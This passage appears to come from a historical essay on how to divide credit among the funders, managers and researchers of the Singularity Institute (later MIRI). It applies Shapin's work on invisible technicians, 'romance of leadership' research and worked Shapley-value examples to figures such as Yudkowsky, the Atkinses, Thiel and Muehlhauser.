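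Shapin (1989) studied the paid assistants of Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, in *The Invisible Technician*. They worked his apparatus, made observations and recorded results, but Boyle seldom named them in print. He was more likely to mention them when something had gone wrong. Shapin explained the omission largely by their social position. Readers trusted Boyle's word because he was a gentleman, whereas his assistants were servants working under his direction.

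That last point fits the institute well. Amy Willey Labenz's work as an intern is unusually well documented because she uncovered a theft. If she had arrived earlier and prevented it, there might be no record of that work. Shapin's explanation fits less well. Emerson was the institute's executive director and the Atkinses were Yudkowsky's patrons, so none of them was in the position of a servant. They are less visible mainly because they published less.

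Research on leadership suggests that people give managers too much credit. Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985) used the phrase "romance of leadership" for the habit of attributing an organization's results to its leaders and neglecting employees, markets and luck. They studied press coverage, academic journals and students' interest in leadership, and ran three experiments. They thought the habit was strongest when an organization did extremely well or extremely badly.

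In 1987, James Meindl and Sanford Ehrlich gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company and varied only the explanation for its performance. Students who read that its leaders were responsible rated the company as more profitable and less risky than students who read that its employees, its market or government regulation were responsible. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues ran four new studies in *The Romance of Leadership*, two of them close copies of the original, and did not find this effect. The idea that people give leaders too much credit therefore has less experimental support than its fame suggests. The new results do not refute the 1985 paper, though, because people may give leaders too much credit without also thinking better of the company.

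The theory fits the institute only if "leader" means the person the public sees as its leader. Writers usually treat Yudkowsky as that person, though other people ran the institute. The theory is more useful as a warning about Muehlhauser's reputation. MIRI reported that its funding grew by about 75% in 2013, but McCaleb's gift accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, so the growth doesn't prove that Muehlhauser managed the institute well. His reforms may have helped win the gift, or he may have been lucky. MIRI also warned that the comparison with earlier years was difficult, because some supporters had previously bought Summit tickets instead of donating and others had moved their gifts to the Center for Applied Rationality. The same caution applies to blaming Emerson or Vassar for everything that went badly before 2011.

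### Dividing credit by arithmetic

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, is a way of dividing the result of joint work. If people join a project one at a time, each person's contribution is the amount the total rises when they join. That amount depends on the order in which people join, so each person's Shapley value is their average contribution across every possible order.

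Suppose a researcher working alone would produce something worth 4, a funder alone would produce nothing, and the two together would produce 10. If the researcher joins first, he adds 4 and the funder adds 6. If the funder joins first, she adds nothing and the researcher adds 10. Averaged over the two orders, the researcher adds 7 and the funder adds 3.

A funder's share can fall even if she gives as much as before. With a second funder who would do just as well, but whose money adds nothing once the project has one funder, the first funder's share drops from 3 to 1. The three can join in six possible orders. The researcher comes first in two of them and adds 4, and in the other four he joins after a funder and adds 10, so his average is 8. Each funder adds 6 only in the one order where the researcher comes first and she comes second, so her average is 1.

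The table shows how the shares change under other assumptions. The total is always 10.

| Invented case | Researcher's share | Funder's share |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher, one funder | 7 | 3 |
| One researcher, two interchangeable funders | 8 | 1 each |
| One researcher, five interchangeable funders | 9 | 0.2 each |
| Two interchangeable researchers, one funder | 3 each | 4 |
| One funder, and a researcher who can produce nothing alone | 5 | 5 |

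The division of credit depends heavily on who could have been replaced, researchers as well as funders. If there is one funder and two interchangeable researchers, the funder gets more credit than either researcher. The last row matters too, because Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that his work could not realistically be done part-time. If he was right, he would have produced much less without a salary, and the Atkinses' share of the credit as funders should be larger.

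### Could somebody else have paid?

The Atkinses were hardest to replace in 2000, a year with no record of a rival offer. Yudkowsky might have found another sponsor eventually, but he was in a hurry. The couple's early support therefore resembles that of the single funder in the example. Their support was somewhat easier to replace by November 2002, when another donor stepped in.

Whether another donor could have replaced Thiel is harder to judge. MIRI's lifetime totals for his foundation and for Tallinn are almost the same, about $1.63 million each, but the totals are undated. Tallinn's first known challenge came in 2010, five years after Thiel's. He could have replaced Thiel only if he would also have given in 2005, when no other known supporter was offering $100,000.

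If Zahra and Brian Cartmell would have given without Thiel, he was already easier to replace by 2007. If his name had reassured them, their donations were partly a result of his support, and counting them as substitutes would unfairly reduce his share of the credit. There is no good evidence either way.

Thiel was much easier to replace by the time he stopped giving. He had provided at least a third of the institute's income in 2010, but his $250,000 was about 15% of what MIRI raised in the year to February 2014. He may even have helped the institute find his successors, because the donor with the $10,000 check believed that a matching offer from Thiel that winter did not apply to people who were already large donors. After he stopped giving, the institute's revenue fell in 2014 but almost returned to its 2013 level in 2015.

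It is harder to say who could have replaced the managers. The executive director post had been empty for more than three years when Emerson took it, which suggests that few suitable people wanted it. Muehlhauser was an untrained intern when the institute began to consider him, so perhaps other capable people could have done the job. The institute had also turned away at least one person who offered to help, so managers may have looked scarcer than they were.

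Over time, Yudkowsky became easier to replace as a researcher, but not as a writer who attracted supporters. In the early years there was nobody else to develop the theory of Friendly AI. By 2009 other people were writing the institute's papers, and by 2014 it had a small research staff. MIRI's donor survey is the best evidence that he remained hard to replace as a writer, because no other author at the institute is known to have brought in close to 25 of its larger donors.

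The Shapley value leaves out several things people usually care about when they give credit, including sacrifice. The Atkinses gave until they could no longer afford to, whereas Thiel's first challenge was a small part of his philanthropy. The Shapley value also gives no special weight to the person who had the idea, because it averages over orders of arrival that never happened, including ones in which the funder arrives before there is a plan to fund.

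The method also assigns blame strangely. If a careless manager joins the original researcher and funder, and the only effect is to reduce their total from 10 to 8, the method takes two-thirds of a point from each of the three, because the loss occurs only when all three are involved. Similarly, nobody could have stolen from the institute if donors had not given it money, but blaming the donors would be absurd.

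Finally, dividing credit for the institute's work requires deciding how to measure its value. A donor might count research papers, and Emerson might have counted people who had heard of the singularity. Thiel came to believe that the institute had turned against technology, so he might give its later work a negative value and assign more blame to those who contributed more to it.
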